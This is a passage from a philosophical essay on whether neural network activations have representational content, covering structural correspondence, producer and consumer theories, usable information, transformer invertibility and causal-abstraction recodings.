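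Shea's account requires use, but it also avoids the complaint, because he insists that V must exist independently of how later processing reacts to the vehicles. The psychologist Randy Gallistel is more permissive, and allows a correspondence that exists only through an "interpretive code". Shea objects that a look-up table, which assigns a reaction to each symbol, would then create relations among the symbols just by reacting to some of them in similar ways, without using any structure the symbols already had.

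### Why correspondences are cheap

Structural correspondences are extremely easy to find. Shea takes the dominance hierarchy in a group of macaques as an example. Given any collection with as many objects as there are macaques, we can assign a different macaque to each object however we like. We can then define a relation V that holds between two objects whenever the first object's macaque dominates the second's, so V corresponds to dominance by construction.

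A coin, a key and a button can correspond to three ranked macaques. If we assign the coin to the top-ranking animal, the key to the next and the button to the lowest, V is the list of pairs (coin, key), (coin, button) and (key, button). A different assignment changes the list, but the correspondence remains. The same objects also correspond to any other three things that stand in an order, such as three planets ranked by size. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, correspond under certain mappings to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. Yet producing a usable map was a considerable achievement for the Survey of India.

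If correspondence were enough for content, a layer with enough distinct states, even in an untrained network, would represent the dates of events, the macaques and anything else of the right size. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that such an account "would overgeneralise hopelessly", and describes broad agreement that the system must use or exploit the correspondence. Shea names Cummins (1989) and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) as dissenters who hold that a bare correspondence can be the basis of content.

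A defender of this view could restrict which relations count. The list of pairs for the coin, the key and the button is only a list, but "is to the right of" is a spatial relation that holds between dots on a map whatever we assign to them. If V has to be a physical relation of this kind, most of the trivial correspondences are ruled out.

Too many matches remain, however. Cummins described a driverless car steered by a pin that runs along a slit in a card. When the slit bends right, the car turns right. If someone puts the car in a track whose turns match the slit, it gets through without touching the sides. The shape of the slit is physical, but it matches every track with those turns, as well as any river with the same bends. The card is a guide to one track in particular because the car is in that track and the mechanism uses the card to steer through it.

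Shea sets two conditions: the system must be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to what the system does. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the three calls that mirrors height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so this correspondence fails the first condition and the calls carry no message about height.

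A more natural structure may also go unused. Honeybees have similar dances for similar directions, but a bee deciding where to fly does not compare dances. On Shea's view, each dance represents a direction, but the relations between dances represent nothing. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) discusses a similar possibility in the visual area V4, part of which is organised like a map of colour space. A later stage might pick out the most active response without using the relations between the possible responses. Researchers could then decode the similarities between colours from the map even though the brain did not use them.

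The brain probably does use other similarities between its patterns of activity. Shea cites an experiment in which people judged how alike various objects were. The similarities between each person's patterns of brain activity predicted the peculiarities of that person's judgements. This suggests, but does not prove, that people use the distance between two patterns to judge how alike the objects are. In his replies to reviews of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea reports that Gallistel draws the same kind of contrast between relations among colour representations, which the brain does not compute with, and relations among representations of places, which it does.

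A theory of content can appeal to both use and structure. Shea notes in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* that even Millikan's consumer theory purports to rely heavily on isomorphisms, which are one-to-one correspondences. The structural view differs from hers only if it allows content without any use, and there is good reason to doubt that it should, because correspondences are so easy to find.

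### Reading a unit's meaning from its place in a network

The objection might have less force if real networks had structures so distinctive that only one interpretation fitted them. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) set out to measure this. A string of bits can be an image or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig calls such a representation ambiguous, and measures its ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R. Lässig's motivation comes from consciousness. If a person's brain state fixes what they experience, the same state could not equally be an experience of a red square and one of a green triangle.

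Lässig trained 1,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each from different random starting weights. Another 1,000 were trained with *dropout*, which temporarily switched off a random 20 percent of the hidden units during training, and a further 1,000 were left untrained. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled these units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the weights on their incoming connections.

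The method compares relations between units. Each output unit has 50 incoming weights, which we can treat as an arrow in a 50-dimensional space. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Calculating it for every pair of units gives a ten-by-ten table of similarities. Lässig made a reference table by averaging the tables of five networks whose units had known labels. For each of ten test networks, a program tried all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of the units and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference.

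In a separate test, Lässig trained a decoder on the similarity tables of 800 networks. Another decoder used the similarities between the 784 input units, one per pixel, to estimate how far each pixel was from the centre of the image. R² measures the accuracy of these estimates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average distance.

| Training | Digits identified by matching | Digits identified by a trained decoder | R² for pixel distance |
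|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% | 0.695 |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% | 0.844 |
| None | 12% | about 10% | about 0 |

Guessing would identify 10 percent of the digits. The dropout and standard networks were almost equally good at recognising handwriting, so skill at that task doesn't explain the large gap between them in the matching test. Lässig doesn't know why the pattern reverses for the pixels.

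The amount of structure also mattered. When Lässig used only two output units at a time, matching did no better than chance, because two units have only one similarity between them and swapping them doesn't change it. With more units, fewer relabelings leave the table of similarities unchanged.

Lässig considers the objection that the units' content still needs an external decoder, namely the matching program, and replies that the program finds structure in the networks, whereas an image format imposes a convention. This reply seems fair, though limited, because the similarities between the units would exist even if nobody had calculated them, and the method also worked between networks with different hidden layers.

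But the program got its labels from the five reference networks, and the experimenter knew what their units stood for because of how those networks had learned. Without them, the table shows only that there are ten items and how similar they are to one another. If ten musical notes happened to have the same pattern of similarities as the ten digits, the program would label the notes as digits.

Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure H(I|R,C), where C includes background knowledge such as the type of network and the dataset. A classifier given a dropout network's output weights could tell with 99.8 percent accuracy whether the network had learned handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Lässig suggests that a universal decoder might one day infer the rest of the context too. But that decoder would still have to learn from networks whose subject matter was already known, and telling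 two datasets apart is much easier than ruling out every subject matter with a similar structure.

The standard networks raise another problem for the structural view. Their units identify digits about as well as those of the dropout networks, yet matching assigned them the right digit only 38 percent of the time. If a unit got its content from a distinctive position in the structure, many of these units would have no definite content, even though they do the same job as the dropout units. It seems more natural to say that a unit stands for "seven" because it responds to sevens and the network outputs "seven" when that unit is the most active.

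The perfect score also comes from only ten test networks on a simple task, and it concerns weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Lässig treats weights as a stand-in for patterns of activity in such simple networks. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce similar relations in separately trained networks, but they don't show whether a particular activation pattern has content when nothing uses it.

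### Structure under a mapping that nobody can find

Lässig could not try every ordering of the 784 pixel units, because there are about 10¹⁹³⁰. The trained decoder still recovered a good deal about where each pixel was. So an enormous number of possible mappings doesn't by itself make a structure unreadable.

A one-way rule could have that effect. Suppose one layer codes an object's position along a line as an n-bit number x, with larger numbers further to the right, on a scale too fine for anyone to try every value. The next layer replaces x with g(x), where g gives every number a different code and is infeasible to undo. Let V be the relation that holds between g(x) and g(y) when x is larger than y. V then corresponds exactly to the relation "is further to the right than".

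No feasible procedure can always tell whether V holds. If one could, it would let us undo g. Given g(x), we could choose a number y in the middle of the range, compute g(y), and use the procedure to find out whether x is larger. That would halve the range, and after about n such comparisons we would have x. Since undoing g is infeasible, a comparison that never fails must be infeasible as well. (A method that is often right may still exist.)

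If every correspondence produces content, the scrambled codes represent the object's position. But enough pebbles on Horse Guards Parade would represent it too, so we learn very little about the network from this answer.

The restricted version of the view is harder to apply to the codes. V has a short and principled definition, unlike the list of pairs for the coin, the key and the button, but it need not correspond to a distance, a direction or any other simple relation between the activations. The codes represent position if a relation counts whenever it has a short definition, but not if it counts only when something could feasibly detect it. The second condition makes content depend on what possible readers can do, which is awkward for a view that was supposed to make readers unnecessary.

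The argument from learning does not show that the scrambled codes have content, so anyone who claims they do needs a different argument. It is plausible that the contour lines had content before the hiker's lesson, partly because she could learn to read them without any change to the map. But a network cannot learn to compare the scrambled codes reliably. On Shea's account, the correspondence is not even potentially exploitable, because the system cannot readily adjust to become sensitive to V.

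Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, describes a much milder kind of scrambling, which works like the coin toss that hid a sentence's tense. A system receives two independent bits, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It stores x₂ unchanged but replaces x₁ with a bit that shows only whether the two differ. A consumer that can read only one of the stored bits gets no information about x₁, while one that reads both can recover it immediately.

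Wu counts something as a system's own content only if the system's actual operations give the right answers about it, and denies that a hypothetical decoder is enough. This is a definition, so it doesn't refute someone who uses "content" more broadly. But it distinguishes what a pattern determines from what the system can do with it, which the structural view tends to conflate.

The scrambled codes still differ from the pebbles. When the object moves, the code changes because the network computes g from the new position, whereas the pebbles stay where they are. If this makes us more willing to say that the codes represent position, our reason depends on how the network produced them and not just on the correspondence.

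## The view that content comes from what produced the state

Some philosophers think that a state gets its content from what produced it. On this view, what a layer's activations represent depends on what causes the layer to produce them, and need not depend on how later layers use them.

### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that the content of a signal describes the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. His 1981 book gives an exact definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if

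P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. One of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is a doorbell. If bells in some neighbourhood ring only when there is a person at the door, a ring carries the information that somebody is there. If squirrels start ringing the bells too, a ring no longer carries it, even when a visitor did press the button.

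The definition, like mutual information, ignores computing power. The scrambled string f(X) determines X, so when X contains an odd number of ones, f(X) carries that information, although no feasible decoder could extract it. The definition is also very strict, because it requires a probability of 1. A unit whose sign matches the tense of 90 percent of sentences therefore carries no information about tense. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it a mistake to require certainty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) notes that other philosophers require only that the signal make the fact more probable.

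The variable k, which stands for what the receiver already knows, matters for states that are uninformative on their own. If a coin toss decides whether to reverse the digit that codes a sentence's tense, the digit carries information about the tense only for someone who knows how the coin landed. Dretske left k out of his later theory of content because knowledge already has content and so can't help explain it.

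### Too much information, and no errors

Information of this kind is everywhere. Sunburn varies with exposure to ultraviolet light, but nobody thinks it represents the exposure. A layer's activations likewise depend on a sentence's tense, length and spelling, and on the previous layer's activations. In 1981 Dretske narrowed what counts as content by identifying the content of a cognitive state with the most specific information it carries. By that rule, if f(X) were a cognitive state, its content would be the whole string X, and the odd-or-even fact would be only part of the information it carries.

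But the rule leaves no room for error. If a state carries the information that a sentence is in the past tense, the sentence is in the past tense, so the state can't be wrong. Dretske answered that a state gets its content during a learning period in which it occurs only when the fact holds, and that it can occur falsely afterwards. Cummins, in *Covariance III*, replies that animals seem to learn without ever reaching perfection. He also asks whether the state would have occurred falsely during the learning period if a situation that later caused a mistake had come up then. If so, its perfect record was just luck.

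Jerry Fodor tried to allow for error by comparing causal connections. Mice cause thoughts of mice, and so do shrews, because they look like mice. Fodor argued that the shrew connection depends on the mouse connection but not the other way round. If mice didn't cause these thoughts, shrews wouldn't either, but mice would still cause them in someone who had learned to tell the animals apart. He concluded that the thoughts mean "mouse" and are mistaken when a shrew causes them. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, objects that the asymmetry comes from imagining a different change in each case. We break the mouse connection by supposing that a mousey look no longer triggers the thought, but we break the shrew connection by supposing that shrews no longer look mousey. If we made the first change in both cases, the two connections would break together.

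If Fodor's account works, it could give content to an activation that nothing reads. Suppose a layer goes into its "past" state when it processes "You had better go now", because "had" usually marks the past. This response may well depend on the layer's response to ordinary past-tense sentences, whether or not any later layer responds to the state. But Fodor also held that genuine representations must have causal powers, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, and an activation that affects nothing later has no relevant causal powers.

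Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, defends a statistical account on which a mental state represents an item if the item can cause the state and shares more mutual information with it than any rival does. Other items sometimes trigger the state too, and Usher treats these errors as noise. The account requires neither a reader nor a biological function. But it is limited to mental states, and if it were applied to everything, it would imply that sunburn represents ultraviolet light. It therefore assumes we already know which states are candidates for having content.

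### Recruitment brings use back in

By 1986 Dretske held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This excludes sunburn, which doesn't have the function of indicating anything. It also allows for error, since things can fail to perform their functions. If someone fills a car's tank with water, the fuel gauge wrongly shows a tank full of fuel.

Functions can be hard to determine, though. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into oxygen-free mud, away from the oxygen that would kill them. A bar magnet can steer them up into the oxygen instead. In that case the magnets indicate wrongly if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but correctly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

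Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead of the thing itself. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete when the animal dies and stops learning. If a language model's weights never change after release, its list is complete at release. The model may recognise the past tense by verb endings, irregular forms and words like "yesterday", but it won't learn new signs of it.

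In his 1988 book, Dretske added a condition that matters more for unread states. Roughly, a state R represents C if some process recruited R both because it indicates C and to cause a bodily movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that a theory of content has to answer: what makes a state a representation at all, and what gives it one content rather than another. On Dretske's later view, a state's content is determined by what it indicated, but the state is a representation only if it was also recruited to cause movement.

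On Dretske's later account, an activation that no process ever recruited to control anything therefore represents nothing, however much information it carries. His earlier account seemed to offer a way to give unread states content, but the later one has the same result for them as the consumer theories. It differs from those theories mainly over what a state represents once something uses it.

### What the frog's cell responds to

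Karen Neander makes the producer more important than Dretske does. Her basic formula, which Martinez quotes in a review of her book *A Mark of the Mental*, applies only to sensory and perceptual systems. A state R has the content "there's C" if and only if the system has the function of producing R in response to C, and of doing so because of C's being C. A system has such a function if natural selection, or something like it, favoured the system for responding that way.

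A cell in the frog's visual system fires when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps at it. On Millikan's account the firing means "frog food", because the snap helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. Neander argues that it means "small, dark, moving thing", because the visual system can't detect nutrients and so can't have been selected for responding to them. On her account, the response spread because such things were usually nutritious, but their being nutritious isn't part of the content.

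The two accounts therefore differ on when the cell is wrong. Frogs with a damaged thalamus try to catch many kinds of things, including an experimenter's hand. The last case in the table is invented.

| What makes the cell fire | "Small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) | "Frog food" (Millikan) |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True |
| A dark pellet flicked past a healthy frog | True | False |
| A hand, in a frog with a damaged thalamus | False | False |
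| A large, pale, edible grub, in the same frog | False | True |

Neander argues that the content she assigns fits the science of vision better, since researchers explain how toads find prey by tracing how their brains process visible features. Her account also gives the natural answer about the kimu, that its state represents red rather than the absence of snorf. Martinez doubts that causes are definite enough to settle contents this precisely. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, whose work on frogs inspired the example, wrote of a system for detecting "an accessible bug".

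There is a related problem about distance. The frog's cell responds to the fly by way of light from the fly. If the fly affects the cell only through the light, information theory guarantees that

I(fly; cell) ≤ I(light; cell),

so the cell carries at least as much information about the light as about the fly. Neander's solution is that the visual system has the function of responding to the thing by responding to the light, and not of responding to the light by responding to the thing. Similarly, if training gave a layer the function of responding to tense by responding to verb endings, the layer would represent tense and not the endings. Martinez doubts that this fits with Neander's appeal elsewhere to what a system can actually discriminate, since a cell can't distinguish a fly from light that has exactly the same effect on the eye.

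If a surgeon cut the connection between the cell and the tongue, the firing would still have content on Neander's account, because the visual system would keep its function. It would also have content on Millikan's historical account, because a consumer once used such firings. The two accounts disagree about whether an unread state has content only when its producer has the right function but no consumer ever benefited from what it produced.

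### Can training give a layer this function by itself?

Ordinary training doesn't seem to supply such a producer. Goldstein and Levinstein tie the function of a set of weights to its role in reducing the loss, and a dependence on tense that no later layer uses does nothing to reduce it. The dependence is a side effect, like the thumping sound of the heart. The frog's visual system doesn't help here either, since selection favoured its response to small dark things only because the response led to a meal.

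Engineers could, however, train the layer directly. Suppose they pick one unit, with activation a, and add a penalty of (a − t)² to the loss, where t is 1 for past-tense sentences and 0 for present-tense ones. For any earlier weight w that affects a, the penalty contributes

2(a − t) × (∂a/∂w)

to the gradient. This can differ from zero even if no later layer has ever read a. The weights then end up as they are because they make the unit respond to tense, which is very close to what Neander requires.

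The penalty calculation is given the correct answer, t, and doesn't use a to find it out, so it is a poor candidate for a consumer, though a defender of consumer theories might call it one. On the producer view, it is therefore reasonable to say that the unit represents tense, and that it is in error if it takes the value 1 for "She drives her car". On Millikan's view, neither is true unless the engineers, or someone else, count as the consumer.

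A probe could easily read this unit. The engineers could produce a state that is infeasible to read by training a layer in the same way to code an object's position, then adding a fixed one-way rule that scrambles the code and keeps only the result. Training shaped the layer but not the rule, so the two together have the function of responding to position only if the engineers' purpose in adding the rule also helps determine their function. If it does, each scrambled code represents a position, although no feasible decoder could recover that position. The scrambled code still wouldn't represent whether the number for the position contains an odd number of ones, because the layer had no function of responding to that.

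Neander did not develop her theory for cases like this, and it is debatable whether either layer belongs to a perceptual system. Outside perception, her formula could also count too many states as representations. The pineal gland may have the function of producing melatonin in response to darkness, but Martinez doubts that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day. Melatonin's function may simply be to make animals sleepy. The trained unit's response lacks even that kind of further effect, which is some reason to hesitate before calling it a representation.

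Usher raises a similar doubt about SINBAD, Dan Ryder's model of how cells in the cortex learn to respond to properties that tend to occur together. Ryder holds that evolution gave the network the function of making predictions, and that a cell is therefore supposed to represent whatever kind of thing it comes to respond to. Usher points out that with different starting connections, the same cell might have come to respond to another kind of thing and predicted just as well. So the network's general function of making predictions doesn't determine what a particular cell is supposed to represent. The penalty on the tense unit avoids this problem because it specifies what the unit should respond to.

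### The right history, but no information left

A state can have the right kind of history and still carry no information on its own. For example, a digit might record a sentence's tense (1 for past, 0 for present), with a fair coin flip then deciding whether to reverse it. The tense helped cause the resulting digit, but the digit is equally likely to be 1 or 0 whatever the tense was.

Neander says that "one event carries information about another if the second causes the first". By that definition, the digit carries information about the tense even though their mutual information is zero. Martinez would rather call this causation and keep "information" for the mathematical quantity. This doesn't show that the digit has content. If the coin toss is a normal part of the system, the system has no tendency to produce a 1 for past sentences rather than present ones, so the system can't have been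 selected for doing so. Only the digit and the coin together could have "past" as their content.

The answer changes if the randomness is a fault. Suppose training gave a layer the function of producing a 1 for past sentences, and damage now makes it reverse half its digits at random. The layer still has that function but no longer performs it, so a 1 still means "past". This seems right, because a car's fuel gauge that is stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is empty, even though its reading no longer carries information about the fuel. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, with a gauge that doesn't respond to fuel. He denied that this gauge is broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. Even if the two gauges were physically alike and equally uninformative, only the one designed to show the fuel level would misrepresent it.

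Usher would reject this use of history. He describes monkey neurons that first responded to pictures of cats and then, after the monkeys learned a new task, to long-legged animals. He thinks such a neuron now represents long-legged animals, whereas a historical theory probably implies that it still represents cats. A defender of historical functions can answer that retraining is a kind of selection and gave the neuron a new function. The faulty layer is a better test of the disagreement because it involved no new training. On Usher's account the layer's digits have no content about tense, while on the historical account they keep the content they had.

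But after the fault, the digit no longer carries information about the sentence's actual tense. A 1 still means "past" whichever tense the sentence had, so if the two tenses are equally common, it is correct only half the time.

Trying to recover the fact by letting the actual cause of each digit determine its content would again make error impossible. A 1 that came from a past sentence would mean "past", and a 1 that came from a present sentence by way of a reversal would mean "present", so every digit would automatically be true.

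The history of a particular digit can still make it about one sentence rather than another, even if the digit is uninformative about that sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a photograph of one identical twin is a picture of her and not of her sister, although it looks just like both. Cummins distinguishes a representation's target, the thing it is applied to, from its content. If I mistake a crumpled newspaper for a cat, the newspaper is the target and "cat" is the content. For the digit, the sentence is the target, and the content has to come from something that 1s have in common and 0s lack. In the faulty layer, that is the function training gave them. If the coin toss was always part of the system, the 1s have nothing in common that favours "past" over "present".

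## The view that a state represents only for a given reader

The owner of an encrypted file can open it and read a letter, while a thief who copies it sees only a jumble of characters. One could say that the file represents the letter for the owner but not for the thief. On this view, whether a state represents something depends on the reader, just as whether a food is poisonous depends on who eats it. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but harmless to most people, and there is no further question of whether it is poisonous in itself.

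Baker and colleagues mention the encrypted file while discussing the eye. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which objects are in view, but extracting it takes a complicated decoder, and each person's brain contains one suited to that person's retina. So one might say that a retina represents objects for its owner but not for an eavesdropper with limited computing power, just as an encrypted file might represent its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it. Baker and colleagues offer this as one way of talking, in a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". They neither choose among the conceptions they describe nor claim to share one themselves.

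### Three levels

The review sorts these conceptions into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. At Level 2, the information should also be relevant to the system's goals and come in a format the system could feasibly use. At Level 3, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

Information can be easy to decode but irrelevant to the task. A rat looking for food in a maze may have a brain state from which a simple decoder could read the texture of the walls, though the texture makes no difference to finding the food. Information can also be relevant but not yet in a usable format. Signals in the retina carry information about an object's identity, which matters a great deal, but the brain has to process the signals further before it can use that information.

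Baker and colleagues illustrate Level 3 with a task in which someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the whole field is drifting. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of single dots or clusters. All of this information is potentially useful, so the states that carry it are all representations at Level 2. Only the states that influence the judgement, perhaps a few, count as representations at Level 3.

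Baker and colleagues do not treat Level 3 as the correct level. Someone might memorise a sentence in a foreign language by its sound, without knowing what it means. The stored sentence doesn't yet help them understand or answer anyone, but it may once they begin to learn the language. Level 3 is of little use to a psychologist who wants to know how the stored sentence helps the person learn the language, whereas Level 2 allows for future uses.

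Level 1 does not involve a reader. Level 2 does, because a format is usable only if something could use it, and Level 3 requires that this reader actually exist and be operating.

### Why mutual information cannot detect scrambling

Suppose a state Y carries information about a fact X, and a rule g replaces each value of Y with a different value, so that no two values of Y end up the same. Anyone who learns g(Y) has narrowed down the possibilities exactly as far as someone who learns Y. It follows that

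H(X|g(Y)) = H(X|Y), and so I(X;g(Y)) = I(X;Y).

This holds whether g is trivial or infeasible to undo. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) suppose that we number every sentence in a language and replace the vector that the language model BERT computes for each sentence with that sentence's number. The numbers have the same mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's vectors do, though they would be impractical to work with. By the same reasoning, an encrypted document has as much mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text does.

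More refined measures based on mutual information also do not show whether a decoder can read the information. In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) set out what neuroscientists look for when they claim that a neural response r represents a feature s, such as the ripeness of an apple. The response should be sensitive to the feature, which they measure as I(s;r)/H(s), and specific to it, which they measure as I(s;r)/H(r). If the feature is a random string X of n bits and the response is its scrambled version f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, then both entropies and the mutual information are n bits, so f(X) scores 1, the maximum, on both measures. It also meets a third requirement, invariance to other features, because nothing except X affects it. Only the fourth requirement, that the response makes its information available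 to later processes in the brain, could rule f(X) out.

### Usable information, with an example

Xu and colleagues build the reader into the measure. Choose a class V of decoders, each of which takes in a state and gives a probability for every possible value of the fact. Score a decoder by its average loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Let H_V(X|Y) be the lowest loss that decoders in V can approach when they see the state Y, and let H_V(X) be the lowest they can approach without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

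I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y).

If V contains every possible decoder, this quantity equals the mutual information. With a smaller class, it can be lower and can depend on how the state encodes the fact.

Suppose a unit's activation has four levels, one for each of four equally common verb forms: 1 for "drove", 2 for "drives", 3 for "is driving" and 4 for "was driving". The past forms are at the two ends. Let V be the set of decoders that each have one cut-off and give one probability of "past" below it and another above it.

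The best cut-off is between levels 1 and 2 (one between 3 and 4 is equally good). Below it, the verb is always past, so the decoder can assign past a probability of 1 and has no loss. Above it are three equally likely levels, only one of which goes with a past verb, so the best probability to assign past is 1/3. The average loss there is −⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔, or about 0.92 bits. The activation is above the cut-off three-quarters of the time, so the overall loss is about 0.69 bits. Without the activation the loss would be 1 bit, so the usable information is about 0.31 bits.

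Swapping the levels for "drives" and "was driving" puts the past forms at 1 and 2 and the present forms at 3 and 4, so a single cut-off between 2 and 3 separates them perfectly. The swap raises the usable information to 1 bit without changing the mutual information.

| | Usable with one cut-off | Usable with two cut-offs | Mutual information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Past forms at levels 1 and 4 | 0.31 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
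| Past forms at levels 1 and 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A decoder with two cut-offs can separate the middle levels from the ends, so it needs no swap. Whether the first code hides most of the information about tense therefore depends on the decoder.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with messages encrypted by RSA, a widely used cipher. For a class of ordinary language-processing programs, the encrypted text carries almost no usable information about some label, and decrypting the text increases that information. Processing can never increase mutual information. If mutual information were all that mattered, the layers of a neural network would seem to achieve nothing, since no layer can have more mutual information with a sentence's tense than the sentence itself has.

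Usable information is also asymmetric, but often in the opposite direction from representation, so its asymmetry does not clearly make it a better candidate for representation than mutual information. Anyone with a copy of a network can easily compute its activations from a sentence, so the sentence carries plenty of usable information about the activations even though it does not represent them.

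Another difficulty concerns the digit that codes a sentence's tense after a fair coin toss has decided whether to reverse it. Xu and colleagues prove that independent variables carry no usable information about each other, whichever decoders we allow. Taken alone, then, the digit represents the tense for nobody. But a reader may already know how the coin landed, and Hewitt and colleagues extend the measure to readers with background knowledge. If D is the digit, C the coin and T the tense,

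I_V(D→T|C) = H_V(T|C) − H_V(T|C,D) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit,

provided that V includes decoders able to compare two digits. That seems a good result, since the digit does tell such a reader the tense. Unfortunately, I_V(C→T|D) is also 1 bit. For a reader who already has the digit, the coin toss would represent the tense, even though the sentence had no influence on how the coin landed. To avoid this, a reader-relative view has to say something about how the state came about, as producer theories do.

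### If every decoder counts

Someone who dislikes this relativity could allow any decoder. A state would then represent a fact if some procedure, however slow, could recover the fact from it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer (the design behind most language models), different prompts almost certainly produce different states at the last position of the prompt. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

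1. Take two different prompts and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their final states, where θ stands for all the network's weights.
2. The parts of a transformer are smooth functions of the weights, in a strong sense that mathematicians call real-analytic. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.
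3. h is not zero everywhere, because some settings of the weights make the network copy the first word on which the prompts differ into the final state.
4. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same state, and steps of gradient descent do not push the weights into the exceptional set.

The result extends to all prompts of limited length at once, because there are finitely many of them. It concerns exact real numbers, whereas computers round, but the experiments suggest that rounding rarely matters. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in several models, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again, they found no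 identical states.

Nikolaou and colleagues then reconstructed prompts from activations. Their method tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the state at the first position, then does the same for each later position. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the activations of a single layer of GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average for 20 tokens. The method needs the states at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone also determines the whole prompt, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. Much of what the last state determines therefore remains unread, and may be infeasible to read.

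*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, since several of their components can map different inputs to the same output. They are invertible only over a restricted set of inputs. The paper prefers to call a model invertible when someone can find the inverse in practice, a definition that already depends on the reader.

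Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This follows from the theorem for any fact that the prompt determines. But the final state also determines whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime, and whether a one-way function of the prompt gives an even number, both in trained networks and in networks with random weights. If content were whatever an unlimited decoder could recover, every such network would represent every fact that its prompts determine, and we would learn nothing about a particular network from being told that it represents tense.

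### Why requiring use does not remove the problem

Moving to Level 3 and asking what the network does with a state does not by itself avoid the problem. To show that a network uses a variable, researchers first have to decide which changes to the activations count as changes to that variable. That decision requires a mapping between activations and the variable, and the problem returns if the choice of mappings is unlimited.

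Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a method called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task and looks for an invertible recoding of the network's activations in which some of the recoded numbers serve as the algorithm's variables. To test the recoding, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those numbers from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's would.

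One of their tasks uses prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. If a researcher moves the value "first" into this prompt, the network should answer "Kristi".

With a flexible enough recoding, this test succeeded 100 percent of the time on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. It also worked on a model with 410 million weights throughout its training, though the model only began to master the task around step 3,000. Linear recodings, by contrast, came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained, and their score roughly followed the model's own performance.

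Under certain assumptions, Sutter and colleagues also prove that for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some recoding matches the two perfectly. One assumption is that each layer's state determines the input, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues prove. Another is that for each possible output, every layer has some state that would produce it. Together, these allow a recoding to compute whatever the algorithm needs from the state, then map the result to a new state that makes the network give the required answer.

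Linear recodings may miss information that a network codes in a more complicated way, but unrestricted ones let researchers find any algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust the linear results in this case but cannot give a principled reason.

Sutter and colleagues found that their recodings generalised to new prompts with familiar names but failed on names that did not occur in the recodings' training data. If a recoding had found a variable that the network itself used for the order of names, it should have worked with new names too. Testing on unfamiliar cases can therefore expose some spurious mappings.

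### Putnam's rock and the cost of a mapping

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a simpler version of this problem when he argued that an ordinary rock could count as running any program. Over four seconds, the rock's atoms pass through four different arrangements, r₁ to r₄. Suppose a program has two states, A and B, and goes through them in the order A, B, A, B. If we let A stand for "r₁ or r₃" and B for "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. With different labels, the rock would count equally as running a different program.

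These labels cover only the rock's actual history, whereas a program also determines what would happen if the input were different. That is a good objection to the rock example, but the recodings that Sutter and colleagues trained do predict the effects of many different changes, even in random networks. Correct predictions of this kind therefore can't be enough when any mapping is allowed.

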